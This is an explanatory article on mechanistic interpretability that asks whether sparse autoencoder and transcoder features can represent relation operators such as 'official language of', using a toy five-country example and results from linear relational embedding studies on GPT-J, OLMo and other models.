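# Whether sparse dictionary features can capture relation operators

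## What is a relation operator, and what is a dictionary feature?

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, which its layers revise step by step until the model can predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such computations, want to break these lists into parts that a person can name, called features. Two of their main tools for this are the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder. Many features match things that a text can contain or mention, such as a bridge, a country or a legal term. A relation such as "official language of" instead leads from one representation to another, for example from Senegal to French or from Mexico to Spanish. Whether a dictionary of features can describe a relation depends a good deal on how one defines "relation operator" and "dictionary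 feature".

### Activations, features and superposition

An activation is the vector of d numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Since d is fixed for a given model, one can picture each activation as an arrow in d-dimensional space. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021 used in much of the work on relations, d is 4,096.

Most work on features assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of meaningful directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

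x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is an arrow of length one that stands for a feature, and each a says how strongly that feature is present. "Feature" is a slippery word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the last and conceded that it is slightly circular. The usage here is more modest. A feature is a direction in activation space that a dictionary method treats as one unit of meaning, whether or not the model does the same.

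A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions the space can hold grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of these directions to store more features than there are dimensions. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) formalizes this with three conditions. There are more features than dimensions, every feature vector has length one, and the inner product of any two distinct feature vectors is at most some small ε in absolute value.

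The natural measure of a feature's strength in x is the inner product of x with the feature's direction v. Under superposition, this gives the true strength plus interference from every other active feature, each contributing up to ε times its own strength. The total interference could swamp the signal when thousands of features are active, but it need not when only a few dozen are. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs.

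Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to each neighbour's reading. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that features that are frequent, important or sensitive to error tend to get directions with less interference, while rare features share directions. It is much less clear how far the small network's geometry carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues said.

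### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model stores features in superposition, single neurons will respond to unrelated things, and someone has to find the directions by other means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a large stock of recorded activations:

z = ReLU(E x + b), x ≈ D z

The encoder E turns the d numbers of x into a much longer list. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder D then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of its own columns, to which most versions add a constant vector. Each entry of z, together with its row of E and its column of D, is a latent, and the columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises

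‖x − D z‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

so it pushes for accurate reconstruction while charging for every unit of activation, which keeps most latents at zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this loss with the same directions in the encoder and decoder, all of length one. The fixed length matters because training could otherwise dodge the charge by shrinking z and stretching D.

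Dictionaries have grown quickly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features in its main run. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The dictionaries included features for countries and cities. The reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

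Nothing in the SAE loss concerns what the model goes on to do with x. A transcoder changes that with one substitution. It has the same equations, but the target is the output of a layer instead of its input:

z = ReLU(E x + b), y ≈ D z, where y is what the layer computes from x

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied this to MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately (attention layers move information between positions). They point out that a transcoder differs from an SAE only in its training target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each. To test what a latent does there, the experimenter changes z to some z′ and adds D(z′ − z) to the layer's real output.

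Researchers say a latent "reads" the direction in its encoder row, by taking an inner product with it, and "writes" its decoder column, by adding a multiple of it. In a transcoder the two directions can have different meanings. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for describing SAE latents as read-write pairs too. In Llama-3.1-8B they found that latents in early layers tend to read the directions of recognisable input tokens, while latents in late layers tend to write toward recognisable output tokens. The pair matters for relations because an active latent contributes its decoder column times (encoder row · x + bias). This is already a map from vectors to vectors, but a very limited one, because every output is a multiple of the same column.

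### Relations as maps

The usual way to write down a fact is as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). A relation operator is a map that takes the vector s for the subject to a vector o for the object. The form that most of the literature uses is

o = W s + b

with a d × d matrix W and a constant vector b (unconnected with the b of the SAE), both of which depend on the relation and stay the same for every subject.

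The idea predates current language models. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices, and trained both together from triples. Their simplest case is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting wraps round after 9. If the digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, "plus 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which carries 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252). One small matrix does this for all ten digits. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, applied the same form, with the added b, to trained language models. In their version, s is the activation at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and o is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. They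 call the fitted map a linear relational embedding, or LRE, and report that it approximates the model well for some relations and badly for others.

A feature and an operator are therefore objects of different types. A feature direction has d numbers, while W has d². Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* that for GPT-J this means 4,096 numbers against more than 16 million for each relation. The larger figure is an upper bound on the numbers needed to describe W, since the matrix can have a simple structure. Paccanaro and Hinton were already worried about the number of parameters and suggested building the matrices for many relations from a smaller shared set.

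If W is the identity matrix, the operator reduces to o = s + b, and the relation is a single vector added to the subject. The well-known word arithmetic in which king − man + woman lands near queen is an example. An ordinary dictionary direction could represent a relation of this kind. But adding the same vector to every subject, which is called a translation, preserves all the differences between subjects. France and Senegal need the same answer to a question about language, yet a translation leaves them as far apart as they were before. Hernandez and colleagues tested translations as a baseline and found that they matched the model less often than maps with a fitted W.

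### A worked example with five countries

A toy case makes the distinctions easier to check. Suppose that the vector for a country is the sum of one direction for its identity, one for its language and one for its continent:

| Country | Identity | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | id(France) | lang(French) | cont(Europe) |
| Senegal | id(Senegal) | lang(French) | cont(Africa) |
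| Spain | id(Spain) | lang(Spanish) | cont(Europe) |
| Mexico | id(Mexico) | lang(Spanish) | cont(America) |
| Peru (held out) | id(Peru) | lang(Spanish) | cont(America) |

All the directions are orthonormal (each has length one and is at right angles to the others), so there is no superposition. Two further directions, ask(language) and ask(continent), represent the question. When the model has to give the language of France, the activation is France + ask(language). The answers also have directions, such as ans(French) and ans(Europe). Dictionaries and operators are fitted using only the first four countries, and Peru is held out for the test.

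The operator for language is easy to write down (the ᵀ marks a direction that the matrix reads):

W_lang = ans(French) lang(French)ᵀ + ans(Spanish) lang(Spanish)ᵀ

For France, W_lang maps the one unit of lang(French) to ans(French), and the identity and continent parts have no effect. W_cont does the same for continents, with three terms. Neither matrix can compute the other's relation, and no single affine map on the combined activation can compute both. Such a map would change its output by the same amount whenever the question changed from language to continent, but the output has to change from French to Europe for France and from French to Africa for Senegal. Selecting the right relation therefore requires a nonlinear operation.

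The example simplifies the operator's task by putting lang(Spanish) into Peru's vector from the start, so the operator only has to read out an attribute that is already there. Real models may well work this way for many facts, because their earlier layers add information about a subject to its vector. The rotation that adds 3 to a digit has to do more, because the vector for 4 doesn't already contain a representation of 7 to read out.

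An SAE also might not find the directions in the table. France's vector has length √3. Rebuilding it from three separate latents adds 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the sparsity term, while a single latent that points straight at France adds √3, or about 1.73. With four countries and at least four latents, the loss is therefore lower with one latent per country, which leaves no latent for "French-speaking". Latents for shared parts start to lower the loss when there are more combinations than latents.

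### What "capturing a relation" can mean

Saying that a dictionary captures "official language of" could mean that it *marks* the relation. A latent that reads ask(language) is active on every question about language and on none about continents. This is information about what the model is doing, and may be useful for monitoring or steering. But the latent writes the same thing whether the country is France or Mexico, so it cannot explain why the model answers French for one and Spanish for the other.

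A stronger claim is that part of the dictionary *reproduces known pairs*. Consider this matrix:

W_table = ans(French) id(France)ᵀ + ans(French) id(Senegal)ᵀ + ans(Spanish) id(Spain)ᵀ + ans(Spanish) id(Mexico)ᵀ

This map is linear, like W_lang, and gives the right language for all four countries. But it is a lookup table, so it returns zero for any other country, such as Peru.

The most demanding sense is that the dictionary *carries out the map*: it gives the right answer for entities not used in the fitting, and for the right reason. Linear relational embedding was originally meant to generalise in this way. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) state the goal as being able to "infer new instances" of a relation. In their report of the year before, they trained on 70 of the 90 possible triples for the ten digits and got all 90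 right. With a family tree, they withheld every statement of who Colin's aunts were, and the trained vectors and matrices still picked out both women, which a lookup table could not have done.

New entities alone are a weak test when there are few possible answers, because a map that ignores its input and always returns Spanish is right about Peru. We can also intervene by replacing lang(French) with lang(Spanish) in France's vector and leaving the identity unchanged. W_lang then predicts that the model will answer Spanish, while W_table predicts French, so we can tell which is right from the model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues ran a similar test. They used the inverse of a fitted W to calculate what to add to the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would name the guitar instead of the trumpet, then checked whether it did.

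The more common intervention in work on dictionaries is ablation, in which the experimenter sets one latent to zero and watches the output, as Liu and Deng do. A large effect from ablation does not show that a latent is a relation operator, because we would expect the same effect from a latent that only marks which relation is being asked about. For example, deleting ask(language) would spoil the answer to every language question, even though that direction contains no answers.

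## Do language models apply relations as linear maps?

The matrices that Paccanaro and Hinton obtained fitted well partly because training could adjust the concept vectors and the relation matrices together. Minimising the distance between R a (a relation's matrix times a concept's vector) and the right answer b would not have been enough, since shrinking everything to zero also makes that distance zero. They instead maximised, over all triples, the logarithm of

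exp(−‖R a − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖R a − v‖²)

where the sum runs over every concept vector v, so that R a had to land closer to b than to the alternatives. Adding knowledge afterwards was cheap for concepts and more expensive for relations. In a two-dimensional number task, a single triple was enough to place a missing number, while a missing operation took four to six, because a matrix has more free parameters than a vector.

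Language models are trained to predict the next token, so if a single matrix maps Senegal to French and Mexico to Spanish, that linearity is a by-product of training. Before asking whether a dictionary can capture such maps, it helps to know to what extent they exist.

### Reading a map off the model's derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues estimate the map without training anything. Let F be everything the model computes between the subject's vector s, at some earlier layer, and the final-layer vector o, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. F is highly nonlinear, but close to any one subject s₀ it has a first-order approximation:

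F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀) = J s + (F(s₀) − J s₀)

J is the Jacobian at s₀, the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j says how fast output i changes with input j. A single subject therefore already gives a matrix and a constant. To reduce noise, they average over eight subjects:

W = mean of Jᵢ,  b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ)

The prompt for each of the eight also contains the other seven with their answers, which indicates the relation the model should complete.

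When they moved from one subject to another, the output changed more than W predicted, by a factor of about 2.5 for an athlete's sport and 4.3 for the birthplace that the model associates with a name. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the model and so hides the size of a change. To compensate, they multiply W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. This ad hoc correction raises average faithfulness from 0.43, with β at 1, to 0.59. With β at 0, the map ignores the subject and always returns b, yet average faithfulness is still 0.17.

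Faithfulness here is the share of new subjects for which βW s + b leads to the same top token as the full model. The second test, which they call causality, is the edit that swaps Miles Davis's trumpet for a guitar. To change the answer from o to o′, they add

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

to the subject's vector while the model is running, and count a success if o′ becomes the top prediction. A full inverse would amplify noise from the directions that W nearly erases, so they keep only the strongest ones, between 17 and 243 of the 4,096 depending on the relation. This suggests that the useful part of W is much simpler than its size implies. (Applying the same inverse to a single answer yields a direction for that answer, which is a more natural object for a dictionary.)

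### Where the maps work and where they fail

The dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject–object pairs. It covers facts, common sense, word forms and stereotypes such as the gender associated with an occupation. The evaluation uses only the roughly half of the pairs that GPT-J gets right. Almost half of the relations have a faithfulness above 60 percent.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model from 2025, using 28 of the relations. They chose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects they used for scoring, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

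| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 0.95 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Capital of a country | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Language of a country | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Currency of a country | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Headquarters of a company | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
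| Father of a person | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| CEO of a company | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Like translations, the identity map (decoding s directly) and a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples did worse than the Jacobian method when Hernandez and colleagues tested them in GPT-J. The Jacobian method itself did poorly when they applied it to the subject's raw token embedding, before any layer had processed it, so its success evidently depends in good part on the layers that build up the subject's vector.

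Causality is higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. This may be because an edit only has to push the vector far enough in roughly the right direction, whereas for faithfulness the map must produce the right answer on its own. I would not take the causality score of 0.98 for currencies as evidence that the map describes the currency relation well.

Linear methods fail on some relations. GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods the team tried matches its answers more than 6 percent of the time, at any layer. The worst results tend to be for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. One explanation the team offers is that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

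A linear map may exist even when the Jacobian method scores low. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that use only a sentence's vector to predict how Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B would answer a question about the sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truth. For tense and truth, the probes agreed closely with both models on held-out sentences (F1 above 0.90). The Jacobian method came close to the probes only for truth, and its results depended heavily on β. However, these questions have only two to twenty possible answers, so it is unclear whether a trained probe would do better than the Jacobian method at predicting CEOs.

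*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a strong relationship between how often a relation's subjects and objects occur together in the training text and how readily a model forms a linear representation of that relation.

### Why fitting the known pairs proves little

Suppose that a relation has n known subjects whose vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Write the subject vectors as the columns of a matrix S and the answer vectors, in the same order, as the columns of O. Then the matrix

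W = O (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀ

satisfies W S = O exactly, *whatever O contains*. Someone could shuffle the answers at random and still find a linear map that reproduces every pair. Vectors with thousands of entries are normally linearly independent as long as there are fewer of them than dimensions. The largest relation in the dataset has 994 subjects, against 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J.

In the toy example, applying the formula to France, Senegal, Spain and Mexico with their correct languages produces a matrix that gets all four right. For Peru, which was not used in the fit, the matrix returns 0.76 of ans(Spanish) and −0.04 of ans(French), which is also right. If the answers for Senegal and Mexico are swapped, the formula again produces a matrix that fits all four pairs perfectly, but for Peru it returns 0.56 of ans(French) and only 0.16 of ans(Spanish). The two matrices differ on Peru, despite fitting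 their own four pairs equally well, because the correct answers line up with something that the countries' vectors share and the swapped answers do not.

This is a practical problem for anyone who fits such maps by regression. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had fewer training pairs than dimensions for every relation they studied, in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. Infinitely many maps fit such data, so they added a penalty on large weights to select one, and evaluated it only on the held-out quarter of the pairs. The Jacobian method is less prone to this problem, because the derivatives at eight subjects determine the map, and it can't be adjusted to fit the answers.

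Even on held-out subjects, faithfulness scores can be misleading when answers repeat. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for the university that a person attended has a faithfulness of 0.59. But scoring uses only the first token of the answer, and Rohweder and colleagues note that the model's answer is "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that returned "University" for everyone would also score 0.59. Two relations with years as answers initially scored 1.00 because both the model and the map produced a space before the digits. After Rohweder and colleagues noticed this and moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Faithfulness scores therefore need to be compared with the score a constant answer would get.

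Invented subjects provide a different kind of held-out test, because a map gives some output for any vector, while a lookup table has no entry for a subject that does not exist. Lu and colleagues made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a building called Tedoso Hall, and asked four models about them. The more linear a relation was on real entities, the more often the models invented an answer (the United States, for Tedoso Hall) instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model. General maps would explain this result, but a habit of falling back on a common answer could produce a similar pattern, and the study's controls do not fully separate the two explanations.

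### Separate relations or shared properties?

If each relation had its own unrelated matrix, a dictionary would have to store every matrix separately. Christ and colleagues tested how much the matrices have in common by training one small model to generate all 47 of them. The model is an order-3 tensor network: its core is a block of numbers with three indices, one each for the subject, the relation and the object. In the simpler of their two designs, fixing the relation r leaves a matrix of the form

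W_r = P_o (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + cₖMₖ) P_sᵀ

P_s compresses the subject's vector to a short one, and P_o expands the result back to full length. All relations share these two matrices and the small matrices M₁ to Mₖ. Only the weights c₁ to cₖ depend on the relation, and the network computes them linearly from the relation's embedding. This design is close to the shared set of matrices that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed.

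With eight shared matrices of size 100 × 100, the whole collection takes about 930,000 parameters, compared with 788 million for 47 separate matrices. Networks with fewer than a million parameters outperformed both the Jacobian maps and low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation. The comparison with the Jacobian maps is a little uneven, since the network learned from many correct answers and each Jacobian map from eight examples. "Faithfulness" also has a different meaning here. It measures how often the map gives the *true* object, regardless of the model's own output, and the Jacobian maps average 0.41.

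Performance on held-out subjects is much weaker. Trained on three quarters of the pairs, the network matched or beat a majority guess (always giving the relation's most common answer) on 34 of the 47 relations. On a larger set of 79 relations, it beat the majority guess on 49, tied on 8 and did worse on 22, with a mean of 0.42 against 0.30. The shared structure is real, but these figures do not suggest that the small network can carry out most relations.

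To test whether the maps are specific to their relations, the team applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with a characteristic, an occupation and a university degree were interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Relations with countries as answers formed another block, and antonyms formed a third. Some overlaps were superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. The team saw the block structure in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B as well, and concluded that the maps are mainly "property extractors" that pull out a coarse property, such as country or gender, from whatever subject they receive.

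I find this persuasive as a description of the blocks, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the original dataset contains mostly unrelated relations, and its maps worked best on their own subjects and mostly failed on others. Clear blocks appeared after the team added relations chosen because they share a property, and the groups still did not always match expectations (the relations about age had nothing in common). Second, a dish or a landmark is usually connected with only one country, so we cannot distinguish a map that extracts "the country connected with this" from one that computes "the country this dish comes from".

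The team also trained the network on some relations and used it to generate maps for others from their embeddings alone. On 20 held-out language relations, it beat the majority guess in 15 cases, but it succeeded only where a training relation was so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. It did far better on arithmetic, with a mean of 0.96 when the team held out a quarter of 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3". A plausible reason is that the arithmetic relations are densely and regularly spaced, so "plus 6" has neighbours on both sides, while nothing similar lies between "currency of" and "capital of". Arithmetic is also the part of this work that least fits the idea of property extraction, since the same number has to lead to 50 different answers.

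### Which part of the map carries the relation

A better test to distinguish relation from property needs subjects with two different answers of the same kind, such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra and whose largest city is Sydney. Rohweder and colleagues collected 22 such countries for which OLMo-3-7B answers both questions correctly. They then combined the constant term of one relation's map with the matrix of the other's.

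The original map for capitals got 12 of the 22 countries right, and it still got 12 when its matrix was replaced with the one for largest cities and its constant was kept. Putting the capitals matrix into the map for largest cities lowered that map's score from 12 to 8. The constant alone got none right, and neither did the constant combined with another country's contribution, so the subject's own contribution was necessary. A matrix estimated from questions about currency preserved about half of the successes. For 24 athletes, swapping the matrices between "which sport" and "which position" made little difference (22 against 21, and 19 against 21). In these cases, the constant seems to determine the relation, while the matrix brings out what the model associates with the subject.

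A constant can select the relation even though adding the same vector to every subject leaves the differences between subjects unchanged. In the toy example, the single matrix W_lang + W_cont can serve both relations. It sends France to ans(French) + ans(Europe). For questions about language, we add a constant that contains one unit of every language answer. French then scores 2, while Europe and Spanish score 1 each, so the top token is French. A constant made of continents would give Europe instead. Choosing the highest-scoring token is the nonlinear step that selects the relation. For capitals, the constant would have to favour the names of capital cities in general, which is plausible, but the experiment did not check it.

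The test covers only two pairs of relations, and the maps got barely half of the countries right to begin with. The mother and father relations share 748 subjects and would have made a stronger test, but their maps almost never produce the right name. The researchers also chose β = 3 after looking at some of the same subjects.

The constant matters less for morphological relations, such as plurals and past tenses, than for other relations. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) dropped the constant and tested W s alone in GPT-J. On 14 morphological relations, W s reached 90 percent faithfulness, compared with 95 percent for the full map. On other relations, it reached 40 percent, compared with 61 percent for the full map. Because one verb has several forms, the matrices for those forms must differ, and without the constant W itself must encode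 the relation. Additive maps could not reproduce morphology at all.

First-token scoring is again a worry, because it would sometimes count a map that only returned the stem as correct. Xia and Kalita checked the decoded tokens and found that the matrix consistently favoured the correct form over the bare stem. They also tried Llama-7b in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56 percent and the full map scored 68 percent. For the typical colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19 percent, adding only the constant to the subject's vector scored 45 percent, and the full map scored 70 percent. It seems fairly clear, then, that "linear relation" covers at least two mechanisms.

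### How much is already in the subject's vector

For factual relations, several results suggest that the attribute is present before the question has any effect. The maps of Hernandez and colleagues work about as well on subject vectors taken from prompts that contain only the subject. The true answer could also often be read from the subject's vector when they misled the model, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and letting it complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2 percent of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the vector of the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54 percent of cases and in the top three in 71 percent.

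Rohweder and colleagues tested whether one can predict which relations are linear without looking at the relation itself. They averaged Jacobians over prompts of the form "France is known for", and recorded how highly the resulting readout ranked the answer that the model would give to a specific question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. The method did worst at the extremes. Maps for relations with very few answers, such as the continent of a landmark, can be faithful even when the answer ranks low, while maps for parents and CEOs fail regardless. This correlation does not show that the maps use the same information as the readout, but it fits the view that a factual relation looks linear when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent, and that applying the relation then mostly means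 reading out a property of the subject.

That would make relations considerably easier to capture with a feature dictionary. Each term of the toy matrix W_lang reads one attribute direction and writes one answer direction. A dictionary with features for "French-speaking" and for the answer "French" would already contain most of the parts, and a relation marker could serve as the constant. Attention heads would still have to copy the attribute from the subject's position to the place where the answer forms. This shortcut doesn't work for arithmetic, where the answer depends on the operation as much as on the number. These experiments also don't show how a model gets from a company to its CEO.

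## Can a sparse autoencoder feature stand for a relation?

If applying a factual relation mostly means reading out a property that the subject's vector already contains, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on those vectors might capture the relation in some form. A single latent will not normally represent the relation, for a reason that follows from the SAE's equations, but the relation may leave traces across many latents. Researchers have looked for some of these traces.

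### What a single latent can do

An SAE latent can add only a multiple of its own decoder column to the reconstruction. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of latents to the decoder to try to overcome this limit.

Suppose an SAE has recovered every direction in the example with five countries. The latent for ask(language) is then a relation marker. A latent for lang(French) is active for France and Senegal and inactive for Spain and Mexico. A latent for ans(French) is active where the model is about to answer French. So the dictionary can mark the relation and represent an attribute or an answer, but none of these latents maps both France to French and Mexico to Spanish. To do that, a latent would have to add ans(French) in one case and ans(Spanish) in the other.

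A single latent could still produce any answer if its activation were a code number for that answer, because the activation controls how much of the latent's column is added. If the possible answers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a latent with activation t could add kt to the score of answer k, while a constant subtracts k²/2. The total, kt − k²/2, is highest for answer 1 when t = 1, answer 2 when t = 2, and so on. This is conceivable for quantities such as years. For languages, the code would be arbitrary, and SAE training penalizes large activations, so an SAE seems unlikely to learn one.

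A fixed vector can still have a different effect on each subject. Later layers are nonlinear, so adding ask(language) may lead them to produce French in one context and Spanish in another. In that case the later layers contain the map, and the latent only selects it.

### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas asked what a dictionary would look like if the model used matrices to combine features. Their starting point is that a plain sum has no order. If a vector for "Brazil beat Spain" were just Brazil + Spain, it would also be the vector for "Spain beat Brazil". A model can avoid this by passing one of the two through a fixed matrix A:

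z = x + A y

Here x could be the winner and y the loser. Attention layers do something similar when they copy information from an earlier token to a later one, because they multiply it by a matrix.

Now let x and y each be a sparse sum of the same m features v₁ to vₘ. If A is a random rotation in a space with many dimensions, each A vᵢ will be nearly perpendicular to all the original features. To a dictionary-learning algorithm, z therefore looks like a sparse sum of 2m unrelated directions, and a good algorithm will find all of them:

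v₁, …, vₘ, A v₁, …, A vₘ

Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. The dictionary would contain one latent for Spain as winner and another for Spain as loser, and nothing in it would link the two. Longer lists would produce more copies of each feature.

No latent contains A, but A determines which latents are partners, so someone who knew the partners could work out A. The same reasoning applies to a relation operator if the model adds the answer to a vector that still contains the subject's attributes. In the toy example, the activation would be s + W_lang s. The dictionary would hold lang(French) and lang(Spanish) and their echoes, ans(French) and ans(Spanish), but no echo of id(France), because W_lang erases identities. Summing the outer products of each echo with its partner gives W_lang exactly.

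It is hard to tell which latents are partners. Matching lang(French) with ans(Spanish), and lang(Spanish) with ans(French), also yields a matrix that fits both pairs perfectly, just as swapped answers did in the previous section. A convincing test would estimate A from some pairs and use it to predict the partners of latents left out. Dictionaries with millions of latents are large enough for this. Wattenberg and Viégas say that finding many redundant features paired by one linear transformation would be strong evidence for their hypothesis, but no one seems to have published a direct test. They mention only hints, such as a report that an SAE trained on attention outputs found a large family of features for the predicted next token.

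Echoes would also complicate steering. Suppose a layer adds A times the previous token's vector to each token, and v stands for toxic content. The last token of a prompt is usually an innocuous word, so a probe trained on it may learn the direction A v, because the toxicity was in the token before. Subtracting A v might do little to make the output less toxic if the model relies more on v itself. The best direction for predicting behaviour would then differ from the best one for controlling it. Several studies have reported this discrepancy, though it could have other explanations, such as probes that pick up mere correlations.

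### When binding multiplies features

The older literature on representing structure with vectors has another way to combine x and y, the outer product x yᵀ, which is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢyⱼ. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as binding a filler to a role, such as the number 3 to the role of numerator. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the example of the sequence 2, 1, 7, which becomes a sum of three bound pairs: 2 with "first", 1 with "second" and 7 with "third". Multiplying x yᵀ by y retrieves x, scaled by the squared length of y.

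An outer product has d² entries, so a model with d-dimensional activations could store only a compressed version of it. If the compression π is linear and x and y are sparse sums with weights aᵢ and bⱼ, then

π(x yᵀ) = Σ aᵢ bⱼ π(vᵢ vⱼᵀ), summed over all i and j

The building blocks are now pairs of features, and m features can produce up to m² directions. With 10,000 features, the maximum would be 100 million directions, about three times the size of the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many pairs would be too rare for an SAE to find. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a dictionary with features for "inspiring" and for "architecture" but none for the combination. They see something similar in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which has no general feature for English prepositions but has one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of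 poetry.

For relations, this would push the dictionary toward a lookup table. If the model bound the country to the question by an outer product, the SAE would learn a separate latent for each of the eight combinations of the four training countries and two questions, such as "France, language" and "France, continent". Each latent could have its own answer attached. The SAE would have no latent for "Peru, language", even if the model itself could answer that question.

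Wattenberg and Viégas also see grounds for optimism, because factoring such latents automatically would recover the smaller set of features behind them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes one approach to finding shared factors, which uses probes based on tensor products. It is still unclear whether language models bind features in this way at all. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the evidence from earlier networks as mixed, with largely negative results for the image-and-text model CLIP and some positive signs for recurrent networks.

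### Dictionaries of differences

Their most direct proposal for finding relations is to train a dictionary on the differences between token vectors instead of on the vectors themselves. The motivation comes from BERT, a 2018 language model. In its middle layers, there is a fixed linear map M such that, for words i and j with vectors tᵢ and tⱼ, ‖M tᵢ − M tⱼ‖² is approximately the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. One explanation is that the difference between two words' vectors encodes how the words are related, for example as adjective and noun. A dictionary trained on such differences might then contain "relation features".

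The toy example suggests a limit to what this could find. Subtracting a country's vector from the vector for its language gives

France: ans(French) − lang(French) − id(France) − cont(Europe)
Senegal: ans(French) − lang(French) − id(Senegal) − cont(Africa)
Mexico: ans(Spanish) − lang(Spanish) − id(Mexico) − cont(America)

France and Senegal share ans(French) − lang(French), but France and Mexico share nothing, so the dictionary would learn one direction for each language instead of one for the relation. More generally, if o = W s + b, then o − s = (W − I) s + b, where I is the identity matrix, and only b is certain to be common to all subjects. A relation feature found this way would therefore be a marker, unless the relation is close to a pure translation.

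The closest published work seems to be *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025), which trains a dictionary on differences between two *texts*. It subtracts the final-layer vector of one text's last token from that of the other, then trains an encoder and decoder to rebuild the difference from as few changes as possible. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text has about five concepts, but only three change, so the difference is sparser than either vector.

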